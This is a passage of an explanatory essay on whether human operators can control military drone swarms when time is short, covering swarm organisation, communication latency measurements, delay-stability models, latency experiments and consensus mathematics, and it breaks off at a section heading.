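# Human control of military drone swarms when time is short

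## What a swarm is and why delay matters for human control

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another towards a common goal, while a person, the operator, directs the group as a whole. Armed forces are interested in drone swarms for reconnaissance over large areas, for overwhelming air defences and for other work where many cheap machines might do better than a few expensive ones. Directing a swarm takes time because an order has to reach it, spread from robot to robot and alter the movement of the whole group. In combat, the situation may have changed by then. Some researchers have concluded that swarms are a poor fit for tasks in which a person must steer continuously or decide within seconds.

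### What counts as a swarm

Maaike Verbruggen describes a swarm as a configuration of drones, not a type of machine, in *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019), a paper for the European Union's network of non-proliferation think tanks. The drones in a swarm communicate and coordinate with one another. Twenty drones with twenty pilots are therefore not a swarm. Nor are twenty drones launched at one target at the same moment, if they do not communicate in flight; Verbruggen suggests calling such an attack a "proto-swarm". An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, likewise distinguishes a "deluge" of drones from a swarm.

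The distinction matters because it changes how much work the operator has to do. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of how people direct swarms, describes this in computer science notation. If *n* robots work independently and each needs the same attention, the operator's effort grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*). If the robots handle their own coordination, one instruction, such as a region drawn on a map, serves any number of them, and the effort stays constant, O(1). If the robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate by themselves, as when a person drives several robots that are pushing the same box, the effort grows faster than *n*. Constant effort is the main attraction of a swarm, but it lasts only while the group stays whole, because an operator who splits the swarm into five parts has at least five things to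 look after.

Writers disagree about how much central direction a swarm can have. Many roboticists would call a group with a central planner an ordinary multi-robot system, but Verbruggen counts it as a swarm because policy discussions usually do. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, want their field to loosen its definition to include swarms with a leader, as long as the robots still organise themselves locally. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, use a stricter definition that excludes leader-follower teams and also a hundred drones controlled by one person. The disagreement matters because delay arises in different places depending on how the group is organised.

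### Four ways to organise one

Verbruggen and, before her, Paul Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, distinguish the same four arrangements.

Under centralised control, every robot sends its information to one planner, which gives each robot its task. Because the planner has information from every robot, the group reaches a good-enough plan quickly and a commander can foresee what it will do. However, this approach needs a lot of bandwidth and computation, and an enemy can stop the whole swarm by destroying or jamming the planner. Verbruggen adds that centralised swarms are slow to distribute commands.

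Hierarchical coordination puts squad leaders between the planner and the other robots. A nearby squad leader can respond to local events without waiting for the planner's instructions. But each layer adds a relay, and Verbruggen singles out hierarchies as a structure in which reports passed up through leaders reach the operator late.

When robots coordinate by consensus, none of them is in charge. They exchange messages and settle on a common choice by voting, by auction or by repeatedly averaging a value, such as a heading, with their neighbours. In an auction, each robot might bid its distance from a target, and the nearest one takes the job. Consensus works over weak links and survives the loss of any one robot, but it takes rounds of messages, and each robot contributes only what it can observe from its position.

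In emergent coordination, the robots do not negotiate. Each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours and surroundings, as birds in a flock do, and the pattern of the group results from those rules. The robots can be cheap, and they may need no radio contact with one another, so there may be no links between them to jam. However, the commander loses predictability, because engineers can verify every robot and still not know how the group will behave. Verbruggen reports that some researchers doubt whether an operator could abort such a swarm's mission once it had begun to act dangerously.

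Which of these is fastest depends on which response is timed. Scharre expects a decentralised swarm to react sooner to an immediate threat, because no message has to travel to a centre and back, but to take longer to converge on the best plan. The time that matters for human control is how long an outside order takes to change what the whole swarm is doing. A swarm could scatter from a missile immediately but still be slow to turn round when ordered.

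### In the loop, on the loop

An operator who is in the loop must approve an action before it happens. An operator who is on the loop watches and can stop it. In the loop, nothing happens until approval arrives, so the usual harm from delay is a missed target or a failed defence. On the loop, the machine goes ahead unless it receives a veto, so delay can let through an action the operator meant to stop.

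Requiring approval for each weapons release also removes the advantage of commanding a whole swarm with a single order. Kolling and colleagues give weapons release as an example of O(*n*) effort, which grows in proportion to the number of drones, because the operator must authenticate each release in turn. If one approval takes ten seconds, the twentieth drone in the queue waits more than three minutes, however good the radio link. Supervision from on the loop scales better and seems closer to what swarm engineers have in mind. On a ten-point scale of automation, where 10 is fully autonomous, Kolling and colleagues put human-swarm systems at 7 or above. But supervision causes delays too. Verbruggen notes that supervising a system is less tiring than steering it but more boring, and that a person who has to take over in an emergency must first work out what the system is doing. Neither approval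 nor supervision by itself amounts to meaningful human control, a contested standard for how much a person must understand, decide and be able to change when force is used.

### Steering and deciding

Delay also harms different tasks in different ways. Constant control means steering by continuous small corrections, as a pilot does. Delay harms this kind of control even without a deadline, because each correction is based on an out-of-date picture. The operator turns too far, sees the result late and then turns too far the other way, as people do with the tap when a shower is slow to change temperature.

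Recent small-scale experiments support this. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), people steered a physical robot swarm with hand movements, and their most common complaint was latency, which made fine manipulation harder and, for a few of them, weakened the feeling of being in control. They could still steer the swarm, and on average rated their sense of agency at 3.81 out of 5. Constant control also takes attention. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 participants directed a robot that herded a swarm like a sheepdog, either by driving it themselves or by giving it higher-level commands. Driving gave finer control but demanded sustained attention, and 14 of the 24 preferred the commands. Neither experiment resembles combat, where distances are longer and someone may be jamming the link.

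A time-critical decision is a single decision that is useful only if it takes effect within a short decision window, the time between when an event can first be seen and when a response no longer helps. Any delay uses up part of that window. A thirty-second delay still leaves most of a ten-minute window, but if the window is only twenty seconds, the response comes too late. A swarm could therefore respond too slowly to be steered well but fast enough for a decision with a few minutes to spare. It could also follow a pilot's steering smoothly but leave the pilot too little time to judge whether a vehicle is a legitimate target.

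### What the delay consists of

The loop delay, which has to fit into the window, is the time from an event in the field, through the operator's decision, to the swarm's completed response. First, the robots detect the event and send a report. The operator notices the report, understands it and decides, and then the order travels back. Engineers call the travel time of a message in either direction latency. The settling time runs from the order's arrival until the whole group is doing what the operator ordered, within a stated tolerance. During this time, the order spreads to robots that did not receive it directly, and the robots divide up the tasks and move.

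Suppose a swarm is watching the road ahead of a supply convoy. A truck pulls out of a side track, and the operator wants several drones to gather over it and take a closer look before the convoy gets there. In this invented example, the report takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, the decision takes 10, the order takes 2 to reach the drones, and regrouping takes 15, so the loop delay is 29 seconds. The operator's decision takes effect in time if the convoy is a minute away, but not if it is 20 seconds away. Even an instantaneous radio link would save only 4 seconds, which would still be too little.

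### Verbruggen's argument and its support

Verbruggen put the case against swarms in urgent tasks into a few sentences. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. Latency between operator and swarm is higher, and bandwidth more limited, than in other kinds of system.
2. After a command, a swarm can take quite some time to reach the desired state, because the robots have to coordinate and get into position.
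3. A badly timed order can have a different effect from the one intended, or an adverse one, so that the operator sometimes does better to wait. Researchers call this property neglect benevolence.
4. Swarms therefore may not suit applications that need constant control or time-critical decisions.
5. Many military applications are of these kinds.

Verbruggen herself wrote "may", and the qualification is necessary to the argument. Her points about latency, settling and timing come mostly from Kolling and colleagues, who were slightly more cautious. They concluded from the existing literature, without a measured comparison, that latency is higher in swarms. They also mentioned that an operator might be able to broadcast a command to an entire swarm, which would avoid relaying it from robot to robot. They wrote that *some* swarm algorithms need time to converge and stabilise, and the studies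 of input timing they reviewed combined mathematical analysis with experiments in simulation. These limits don't make the premises wrong, but they mean that the premises describe a tendency of certain swarms, and the size of that tendency in any real swarm is unknown.

Verbruggen cites a different source for the conclusion itself, page 34 of *Swarm Intelligence: Concepts, Models and Applications*, a technical report that Ahmed and Glasgow wrote at Queen's University in Kingston, Canada, in 2012. Swarm intelligence is a wider subject than swarm robotics. It includes computer algorithms that imitate ants or flocking birds to search for good solutions to a mathematical problem, with no robots or human operators involved. Verbruggen does not specify which systems the cited page concerns and reports no experiment from it, so it is unclear whether any test supports the warning. A search algorithm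 is unsuited to urgent work if nobody can guarantee that it will find an answer by the deadline, but that is a different problem from a human order taking too long to reach and turn a group of drones. Until someone shows that the page is about this second problem, the conclusion is only as strong as the premises about latency and settling.

The claim that many military applications fall into these categories has no footnote. Verbruggen lists conceivable missions elsewhere in the paper, including dogfights, reconnaissance and nets of underwater mines, but she gives no times for them, and they surely differ greatly in how much time they leave for a decision.

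The effect of delay also depends on how the operator gives orders. Kolling and colleagues found that continuous steering through a leader robot usually requires a tight feedback loop with low latency. Choosing a behaviour from a library, such as "disperse" or "gather", puts little strain on the communication network and may well tolerate delay better, although it is probably more exposed to bad timing. Verbruggen expects choosing from such "playbooks" to be the most common way to control swarms on the battlefield, so her conclusion about constant control applies mainly to a method she expects to be less common. Her conclusion about time-critical decisions is harder to dismiss, but it applies only where law, policy or prudence requires a human to make the urgent decision. Other urgent reactions need not pass through a person, and Scharre counts fast local reaction among the strengths of decentralised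 swarms.

### How mature swarms are

In 2019 Verbruggen judged that operational military swarms were still a few decades away. Academic swarm robotics has since made considerable progress in design methods but little in practical use. Writing in June 2025, Kegeleirs and Birattari knew of no commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm. They explain that most research relies on simulation or on small robots with noisy sensors and unreliable actuators, and that software that works on one kind of robot may fail on another. They also note that many swarm experiments leave out communication between robots or use a highly simplified model of it. Such experiments can reveal little about how long an order takes to spread.

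Hardware tests in the past year or so have been small. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports tests with eight small wheeled robots in an arena of 3 metres by 1. The robots in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and could reliably see 1.1 metres ahead. Most of the group behaviours tested carried over from simulation to these robots, but one, milling, stayed stable over a narrower range of conditions. Settling times from such arenas are a poor guide to those of aircraft that fly tens of metres per second and may be kilometres apart. Few underwater swarm systems have reached sustained field operation either, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026).

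Military developers are further along with large groups of drones, though perhaps not with swarms. Bates and Quick interviewed at least a hundred specialists and wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. Their verdict deserves some skepticism because their standard is very strict and Bates heads a startup that licenses the kind of distributed software they urge the Pentagon to buy. More announcements have followed. In November 2026 the US Army held a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes (Singsit, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, 2026). That month Stassis described the first formation flight of the uncrewed jets that the United States is developing to accompany crewed fighters (*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). The Pentagon is also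 developing software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system with a similar aim for drones, which Aviation Week calls a swarming system (*Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*).

Under Verbruggen's test, whether a group of drones is a swarm depends on what the drones communicate to each other in flight. Drones that fly in formation or have a single operator may be a swarm, but a central computer may instead be assigning tasks to each one individually.

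## Delay on the link between operator and swarm

A radio message normally reaches a drone in well under a second. In trials published in 2025 and 2026, the round trip between operator and drone took between about 5 and 200 milliseconds, depending on the link. Delays of that size can spoil some kinds of piloting, but they are much shorter than the ten seconds each way that Walker, Nunnally and colleagues imposed on people directing a simulated swarm in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). It was the first experiment on how latency affects swarm operators, so it matters whether a real operator could face delays that long, which depends little on the speed of the radio.

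### How long a message takes

Distance adds almost no delay when the signal travels through air, because radio waves cover 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, adds half a second to the round trip, but newer networks shorten this delay by using satellites a few hundred kilometres up. Distance adds far more delay under water, where robots mostly signal by sound because radio barely penetrates seawater. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres per second in water, so an order would take ten seconds to reach a robot 15 kilometres away.

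The recent measurements come from quite different trials. Baltaci, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, flew a drone near Munich with three links at once: a private 5G network, a low-orbit satellite service and a mesh, in which drones relay one another's messages. Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *ReDrone5G*, flew a camera drone over a commercial 5G network in Türkiye and a private one in Norway. *AirSwarm* (2025) reports timings for a small DJI drone hovering ten metres from its Wi-Fi controller. McManus, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs*, built radios for a drone swarm with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Public figures for radios that armed forces already use are scarcer and tend to come from the makers. Defense Advancement's *Silvus Demonstrates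 Large-Scale Tactical Mesh Radio Network* gives one from a manufacturer's demonstration.

| Link | Measurement | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh between drones | Round trip | About 5 ms | Baltaci and colleagues |
| Private 5G, Germany | Round trip | About 30 ms | Baltaci and colleagues |
| Low-orbit satellite | Round trip | 150–200 ms | Baltaci and colleagues |
| Private 5G, Norway | Command and acknowledgement | 67.5 ms | Mehmood and colleagues |
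| Public 5G, Türkiye | Command and acknowledgement | 98 ms | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Swarm radio | One way, no relay | 8.1 ms | McManus and colleagues |
| Military mesh, loaded | Between endpoints | Under 45 ms on average | Defense Advancement |
| Wi-Fi, 10 metres | Command | 26 ms | *AirSwarm* |
| Wi-Fi, 10 metres | Video | 175 ms | *AirSwarm* |

Video took almost seven times as long as commands in the Wi-Fi test, mainly because the equipment has to compress and decompress the video and the link has limited capacity. A pilot who steers by camera is affected by both the video delay and the command delay. On the Turkish network, video took 77.5 milliseconds on average and half the command round trip was another 49, which adds up to about an eighth of a second, not including the pilot's reaction time.

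Relays add little delay. McManus and colleagues found that each extra drone in the chain added about 6.2 milliseconds, so an order passed through ten relays would arrive in about 70 milliseconds. A ten-second delay would require about 1,600 relays. Baltaci and colleagues attribute most of the satellite delay to the network that carries the signal onward from the satellite, rather than to the satellite's altitude.

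Ukraine's experience also suggests that operators can control drones from far away. In April 2026 its defence minister said that remotely operated interceptor drones had shot down targets at distances of "hundreds and thousands of kilometers", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (2026). He was describing individual drones, not swarms, and did not give the latency. But an interceptor must steer quickly to chase an aircraft, so either the link was fast or onboard software controlled the last part of the chase.

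### Where the longer delays come from

Robots that share a radio channel also share its capacity. *Drone MANET Communications in Contested Environments*, by the software company TETCOS, simulates a mesh of 14 military drones, eight of them strike drones. Commands, video, positions and surveillance images add up to about 1.5 megabits per second, not counting the capacity relays use to repeat messages. The total is that low because each strike drone's video is limited to 64 kilobits per second, whereas the single drone on the Turkish network sent nearly ninety times as much.

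When drones send more data than the link can carry, messages queue. Baltaci and colleagues flew a drone near Munich that produced 10 megabits per second, while its 5G and satellite links could each carry only about 5. If one of those links had to carry everything, each second of sending would add a second of delay, so a picture sent after ten seconds would wait ten seconds. In the flights, the delivery rate swung between almost nothing and bursts of about 35 megabits per second. The transmission protocol made the delay worse by delivering packets in order, so packets that had crossed the mesh network in milliseconds had to wait for earlier ones still travelling by satellite. The drone stayed connected throughout, but its data arrived too late for real-time use. Discarding old packets would avoid part of this delay, but the team deliberately tested a system that kept them.

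The operator's information also becomes outdated between reports. In the swarm that McManus and colleagues built, each drone reports its state every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, so a position on the screen can be a second and a half old even though the message that carried it took 8 milliseconds. If two drones transmit at the same moment, their messages can collide, and the operator has to wait for the next report. In a simulation of this network, about 95 per cent of control messages got through with nine drones, and the share fell as the number of drones rose towards a hundred. These results are optimistic because the simulation included no cause of message loss other than collisions. Reporting less often reduces collisions but leaves the operator with older information.

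In the Silvus demonstration, latency averaged under 45 milliseconds, but the network took up to ten seconds to reach 98 per cent visibility of position reports and up to thirty seconds to reach 100 per cent. An operator who wants to know where every drone is may therefore wait hundreds of times longer than a single message takes.

Gathering reports through a leader adds further delay. Kolling and colleagues describe a swarm of 112 robots whose operator received data through a single gateway robot. If the members of such a swarm report once a second and the leader sends a summary once a second, the summary may contain positions almost two seconds old. A second layer of leaders could add another second. Underwater gliders that surface for a brief satellite connection are an extreme case, because the operator receives nothing from them between surfacings.

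Jamming can lengthen all these delays. A jammer drowns the signal in noise, so the radio has to repeat messages, switch to a slower, more robust encoding, or change frequency. Repeats and slower encoding use up capacity, which makes messages queue again. Manufacturers have responded with radios that change frequency automatically, such as the 48-gram model in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Invisible Enablers*. Public measurements of command latency under jamming are hard to find. The TETCOS simulation allows 200 milliseconds for a command, but that is a design requirement and therefore weak evidence of what a jammed network would achieve.

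If the link breaks, the operator has to wait for it to return, and the drones meanwhile follow the lost-link behaviour their programmers set beforehand. Near Munich, without any jamming, the mesh and the 5G network took a few seconds to reconnect and the satellite link took a few minutes. In October 2026 Ukrainian troops cancelled some missions after new restrictions on the Starlink satellite network cut off drones flying as slowly as 110 kilometres per hour, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). The effect on air defence seems to have been small. Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026).

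Verbruggen's premise that swarms have higher latency than other systems is therefore too broad. A message to one drone in a swarm need not take longer than a message to a drone flying alone. Getting an up-to-date picture of the whole swarm does take longer, and the extra delay tends to increase as the swarm grows.

### Why delay defeats constant control

A simple model shows how delay limits steering. Let *x* be the error the operator wants to remove, such as the angle between the swarm's heading and the desired one. The operator corrects it at a rate proportional to its size, *k*. Without delay,

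d*x*/d*t* = −*k x*(*t*),

and the error dies away smoothly, falling to 37 per cent of its starting value after 1/*k* seconds. With a loop delay of *T* seconds, each correction responds to the error as it was *T* seconds earlier:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k x*(*t* − *T*).

The error now dies away only if *kT* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At that value, the heading swings from side to side forever, as the solution *x* = sin *ωt* shows. Its rate of change, *ω* cos *ωt*, matches the delayed correction when *ω* = *k* and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that *ωT* = π/2. Together these give *kT* = π/2. The operator is then still pushing the swarm to the right as it passes the desired heading from the left. If *k* is any larger, the swings grow.

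In Walker's experiment the link alone caused a delay of 20 seconds, so *k* has to stay below about 0.079 per second, and no correction can work on a time scale shorter than about 13 seconds. At that limit the swarm keeps oscillating with a period of 80 seconds, so a useful correction has to be slower. To remove the error without overshooting, *kT* must be no more than 1/e, or about 0.37, which lengthens the time scale to 54 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds the two limits are 0.13 and 0.54 seconds, fast enough for much ordinary steering.

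Simulated driving shows the same kind of failure. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) used a program to steer a simulated car along its lane at 30 kilometres per hour from delayed camera images. With 150 milliseconds of video delay, the car finished every route. With 225 milliseconds, it began to oscillate and finished fewer than half, although it travelled only about 60 centimetres during the extra delay. Delaying the steering commands as well further worsened its driving.

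Unlike that program, which could not adapt, people usually slow down. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people driving a robot remotely became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. In the model, slowing down corresponds to lowering *k*. There was no significant further slowing between 400 and 500 milliseconds.

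Slowing down helps operators cope with delay only if the task allows it. In *ExtremControl* (2026), operators controlled a humanoid robot with their own body movements while the experimenters added delay. The share of ping-pong balls returned fell from 80 to 20 per cent, whereas stacking cubes only took longer, 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6. Each task had only ten trials, but the difference makes sense because an operator can wait to see the robot's last movement when stacking cubes but not when returning a moving ball.

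A swarm can also be hard to steer consistently even without delay. In the shepherding experiment in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, the results of people who drove the herding robot themselves varied significantly with the condition of the swarm, which tended to split into smaller groups when cohesion was low.

### Walker's experiment with ten seconds each way

Walker and colleagues asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated wheeled robots around an open area of 100 by 100 metres. The area held 40 coloured targets, and participants had a worksheet showing whether each of the area's six regions had few, a moderate number or many. A target counted as found only when at least six robots within 4 metres of it detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few targets.

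Participants could order the robots to stop, follow a heading or keep a proper distance from one another. The distance order pushed apart robots closer than 1.5 metres and drew together those more than 3 metres apart. After a heading order, each robot's heading initially differed from the ordered one by a random angle. The robots corrected these errors by consensus, each averaging its heading with those of its neighbours every two seconds. A new heading order brought the random errors back.

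Everyone completed the task under three conditions, in random order and on different maps. One had no latency. In another, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took 10 seconds to come back, so an operator saw no effect for 20 seconds. The third kept this latency but added a predictive display, which drew a pale shadow where each robot would be 20 seconds later if it kept its heading and speed. If an order was already on its way, the prediction stopped at the moment the robots would carry it out.

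| Average result | No latency | 10 s each way | 10 s each way, with display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of the regions with most targets, m² per second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Heading orders given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a 20-second delay, the operators lost about a sixth of the targets and a third of the coverage, and both losses were statistically significant. Performance clearly fell but did not collapse, even though a delay that long would make most continuous steering unworkable. The operators gave only a heading and left the robots to handle the details.

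With the display, participants recovered about two thirds of the targets and half of the coverage lost to latency. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the impediment, because the remaining differences from the condition without latency were not significant. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a study with 21 participants could easily miss a real difference. The paper also reports no direct test of whether participants facing latency did better with the display than without it. The averages suggest that the display helped, but how much is uncertain.

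Connectedness measures how firmly the network of neighbours holds together, and is zero when the swarm has split. Surprisingly, the swarm was better connected with latency than without, apparently because operators who had to wait for results gave fewer orders, which left the robots more time to agree on a heading. This is early evidence for neglect benevolence, the benefit of waiting before the next order. But the swarm still found fewer targets with latency, so the extra cohesion did not make up for the operators' late information.

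Later accounts of the experiment differ from the original paper on two points, and the original is the better guide on both. The survey by Kolling and colleagues, some of whom had run the experiment, says that operators who gave frequent commands did worse. The original found that frequent commands had both costs and benefits. It compared operators by how often they followed a heading order with the order to keep their distance. Those who did so often had a better-connected swarm but larger heading errors. Those who seldom did so covered less ground, but more of their heading orders ended in agreement. The groups found similar numbers of targets, and a parallel publication, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), calls the two strategies "equally successful". The survey also says that the predictive display took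 swarm dynamics into account, whereas the original describes predictions of straight-line movement at constant speed.

### What would carry over to a moving opponent

The targets in this experiment stood still, as the cubes did in the stacking task, so an operator who reacted late could still find them, though it took longer. The robots were also slow. At 0.5 metres per second, they moved 10 metres in 20 seconds, a tenth of the width of the area. A truck at 54 kilometres per hour would cover 300 metres in that time.

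The predictive display would probably still help the operator keep track of the swarm. The interface has each robot's last heading and speed and a record of the orders on their way, which is most of what it needs to predict where the robots will go. Straight-line predictions are crude while the robots are still averaging their headings, but a display could simulate the swarm instead. The interface has no such information about an opponent's plans. If the truck brakes just after the last report, a straight-line display will soon show it up to 300 metres too far down the road. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the error would be at most 3 metres.

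Newer displays do not solve the problem of delay. According to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026), early systems calculated the future view from the known motion of the vehicle and its camera, while some recent ones use machine learning to generate future video frames. These frames could make driving easier, but approving a strike based on them would be dangerous, because even convincing frames cannot show a person who stepped into the road after the last real one.

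Walker's latency was also constant, so the interface could always predict exactly 20 seconds ahead. Queues and jamming make delay vary, which prevents the display from predicting exactly when an order will take effect. However, the participants had only ten minutes of training, and experienced operators might cope better. The habit of giving fewer, broader orders seems likely to carry over to military use, but the loss probably would not stay as modest, at least against an opponent who is trying to get away.

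### How much the operator needs to see

If crowded links cause much of the delay, sending less data should shorten it. *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, by Nunnally, Walker and colleagues in the same research group, tested how little data an operator can manage with. In ten-minute trials, 25 people guided 30 simulated robots through six regions and had to say which region each of six coloured targets was in.

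With high bandwidth, every robot updated its position on the screen twice a second. With medium bandwidth, at most four robots did so, but the swarm also jointly computed a summary, which the operator saw as an ellipse showing the group's position and spread and a number showing how much the robots' headings differed. With low bandwidth, only one robot could report at a time, and the screen showed the last 21 reports, some of which could come from the same robot.

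Operators did as well with the summary as with full data, and worse with low bandwidth. Kolling and colleagues describe performance at medium and high bandwidth as statistically indistinguishable. Their detailed statistics cover the swarm's connectedness and the number of orders but not the scores for matching targets to regions, so the size of any difference on that task is unclear. However, to produce the summary, the robots must first exchange data with one another. This shifts traffic from the operator's link to the links within the swarm, which a jammer can also attack.

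This study also complicates the advice to give fewer orders. Participants had heard that a new order given before the robots agreed could break up the swarm, yet those who gave more orders had better-connected swarms. These participants tended to click near the middle of the group, which drew the robots together. So whether frequent orders do harm depends partly on what the orders are.

An ellipse and a few numbers may therefore be enough for moving a swarm from place to place, but they do not help an operator tell an army truck from a civilian one. At least one drone has to send pictures for that, and pictures need far more bandwidth than positions.

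## How long a swarm takes to spread and carry out an order

An order that reaches a swarm in a tenth of a second can still take minutes to change what the whole group is doing, because the robots have to adopt the order and then move. Adopting it can take less than a second or more than half an hour, depending mainly on whether every robot receives the order itself or has to infer it from its neighbours.

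### Four routes into the swarm

Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways to influence a swarm, and an order spreads differently in each.

An operator who chooses a behaviour from a library only has to send its name, because the robots already carry the program for it. If the operator broadcasts the name, the robots that hear it switch behaviour at almost the same time, and they can relay the message to any that missed it.

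The operator can instead change a parameter of the swarm's current behaviour, such as how strongly the robots align with one another. The message spreads just as fast, but the new pattern has to emerge from many small adjustments. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) timed this with ten small drones flying outdoors in gusty wind. Each drone adjusted its course to two of its neighbours, and a single number set how strongly it matched their direction. When that number rose from 0.075 to 0.4, a loose cluster became a group flying in one direction within about 5 seconds. The reverse change took about 15 seconds, probably because nothing pushes the headings apart and the common direction fades only as small disturbances add up. The experiment did not test how an order spreads from drone to drone,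 because all commands went through a ground station. The 5 seconds cover only the time the pattern takes to form after every drone's controller has the new number.

A third route is to alter the robots' surroundings, usually by placing a virtual beacon on a map. Any robot that comes within range of the beacon changes its behaviour. Robots that arrive later still get the order, and the operator need not know where the robots are, but a robot that stays out of range never gets it. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared beacons with selecting a group of robots and giving it a behaviour directly in *Human-Swarm Interaction*. Thirty-two people took part, with swarms of 50 to 200 simulated robots searching for information. Direct selection generally worked better and scaled better to larger swarms. Beacons seem more useful for standing rules, such as keeping away from a village, than for urgent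 orders.

Finally, the operator can steer one or more leaders and let the other robots follow. Only the leaders then need a link to the operator, which helps when the link is weak, but their influence has to spread through the rest of the group.

### Reaching many robots briefly or a few for longer

*Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, by Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, describes a trade-off between how many robots the operator influences (span) and how long that influence has to last (persistence). An operator who reaches every robot can turn the group quickly, but one who reaches only a single robot may have to keep steering that robot for a long time and may never turn the group.

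In their simulated flocks, some robots' courses depended partly on the operator's input and partly on their neighbours. From their model, they estimated that turning four flocks by 20 degrees, one after another, would take 30 seconds (7.5 per flock) if the operator influenced 70 robots in each flock, and 56 seconds (14 per flock) with 40. In the experiment that followed, 33 people tried to keep as many as four flocks on course. They managed an average of 2.93 flocks with 70 influenced robots per flock and 1.48 with 40. However, in the 40-robot condition they also saw only 2 robots per flock instead of 20, so poorer information may explain part of the drop.

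A robot's effect on the swarm also depends on whether it repels or attracts the others. Brown and colleagues had earlier tried a "predator", a robot that drives others away. The others soon fled beyond its reach, so its influence did not last, and the swarm tended to break up. A leader that attracts other robots led a flock well, but when the robots were supposed to circle in a ring, they gradually left the ring to follow it.

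Adding leaders helps most when it puts nearly every robot within one link of a leader. In *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), operators reached far fewer goals when some robots were two links away from a leader than when all were at most one link away. Allowing three or four links made no significant further difference. *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), in which software chose the leaders, reports the same drop from one link to two.

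### Agreement by averaging

A short equation describes how robots reach consensus by averaging with their neighbours. Let *xᵢ* be the heading of robot *i*, and let *k* be the gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to a difference. The rule is

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *k* Σ (*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the robot's neighbours *j*. With a gain of 1 per second, a robot heading 10 degrees whose two neighbours head 20 and 30 degrees starts to turn at 10 + 20 = 30 degrees per second. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, show that if the links work in both directions and no robot is cut off, all the values converge on the average of the starting values. No robot needs to know how many others there are.

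The speed depends on who has a link to whom. The graph Laplacian is a square table of numbers that records this, with one row and one column for each robot. The diagonal shows how many neighbours each robot has. Every other entry is −1 if the two robots have a link and 0 if they do not. For three robots in a line, the rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). If *L* is this table and *x* the list of all the headings, the rule for the whole swarm becomes

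d*x*/d*t* = −*kLx*.

Any disagreement in the swarm is a mixture of basic patterns, each of which shrinks at its own rate without changing shape. The rates are *k* times the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, which are numbers calculated from the table and written in ascending order as λ₁, λ₂, ..., λₙ. For three robots in a line, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The 0 corresponds to complete agreement, where there is nothing to shrink. The 1 corresponds to a disagreement between the two ends, and the 3 to a disagreement between the middle robot and both ends. The disagreement between the ends shrinks more slowly because the end robots can only communicate through the middle one.

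With a gain of 1, the slowest pattern of disagreement shrinks as exp(−λ₂*t*), so the total disagreement shrinks at least that fast and falls to 5 per cent of its starting value within about 3/λ₂ seconds. If the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate, λ₂ is zero and the groups never agree.

Messages between robots also take time. Suppose that every message takes *τ* seconds and that each robot compares its neighbour's old heading with its own heading at that same earlier moment. Each pattern *y*, with eigenvalue λ, then follows

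d*y*/d*t* = −*k*λ *y*(*t* − *τ*).

This is the equation for an operator who steers with a delay, with *k*λ in place of *k*, so the pattern dies away only if *k*λ*τ* is less than π/2. As the delay grows, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λₙ, exceeds this limit first. With a gain of 1, the swarm therefore reaches agreement only if *τ* is less than π/(2λₙ), as Olfati-Saber and Murray proved in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). The speed of agreement depends instead on the smallest eigenvalue above zero.

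### An example with 40 robots

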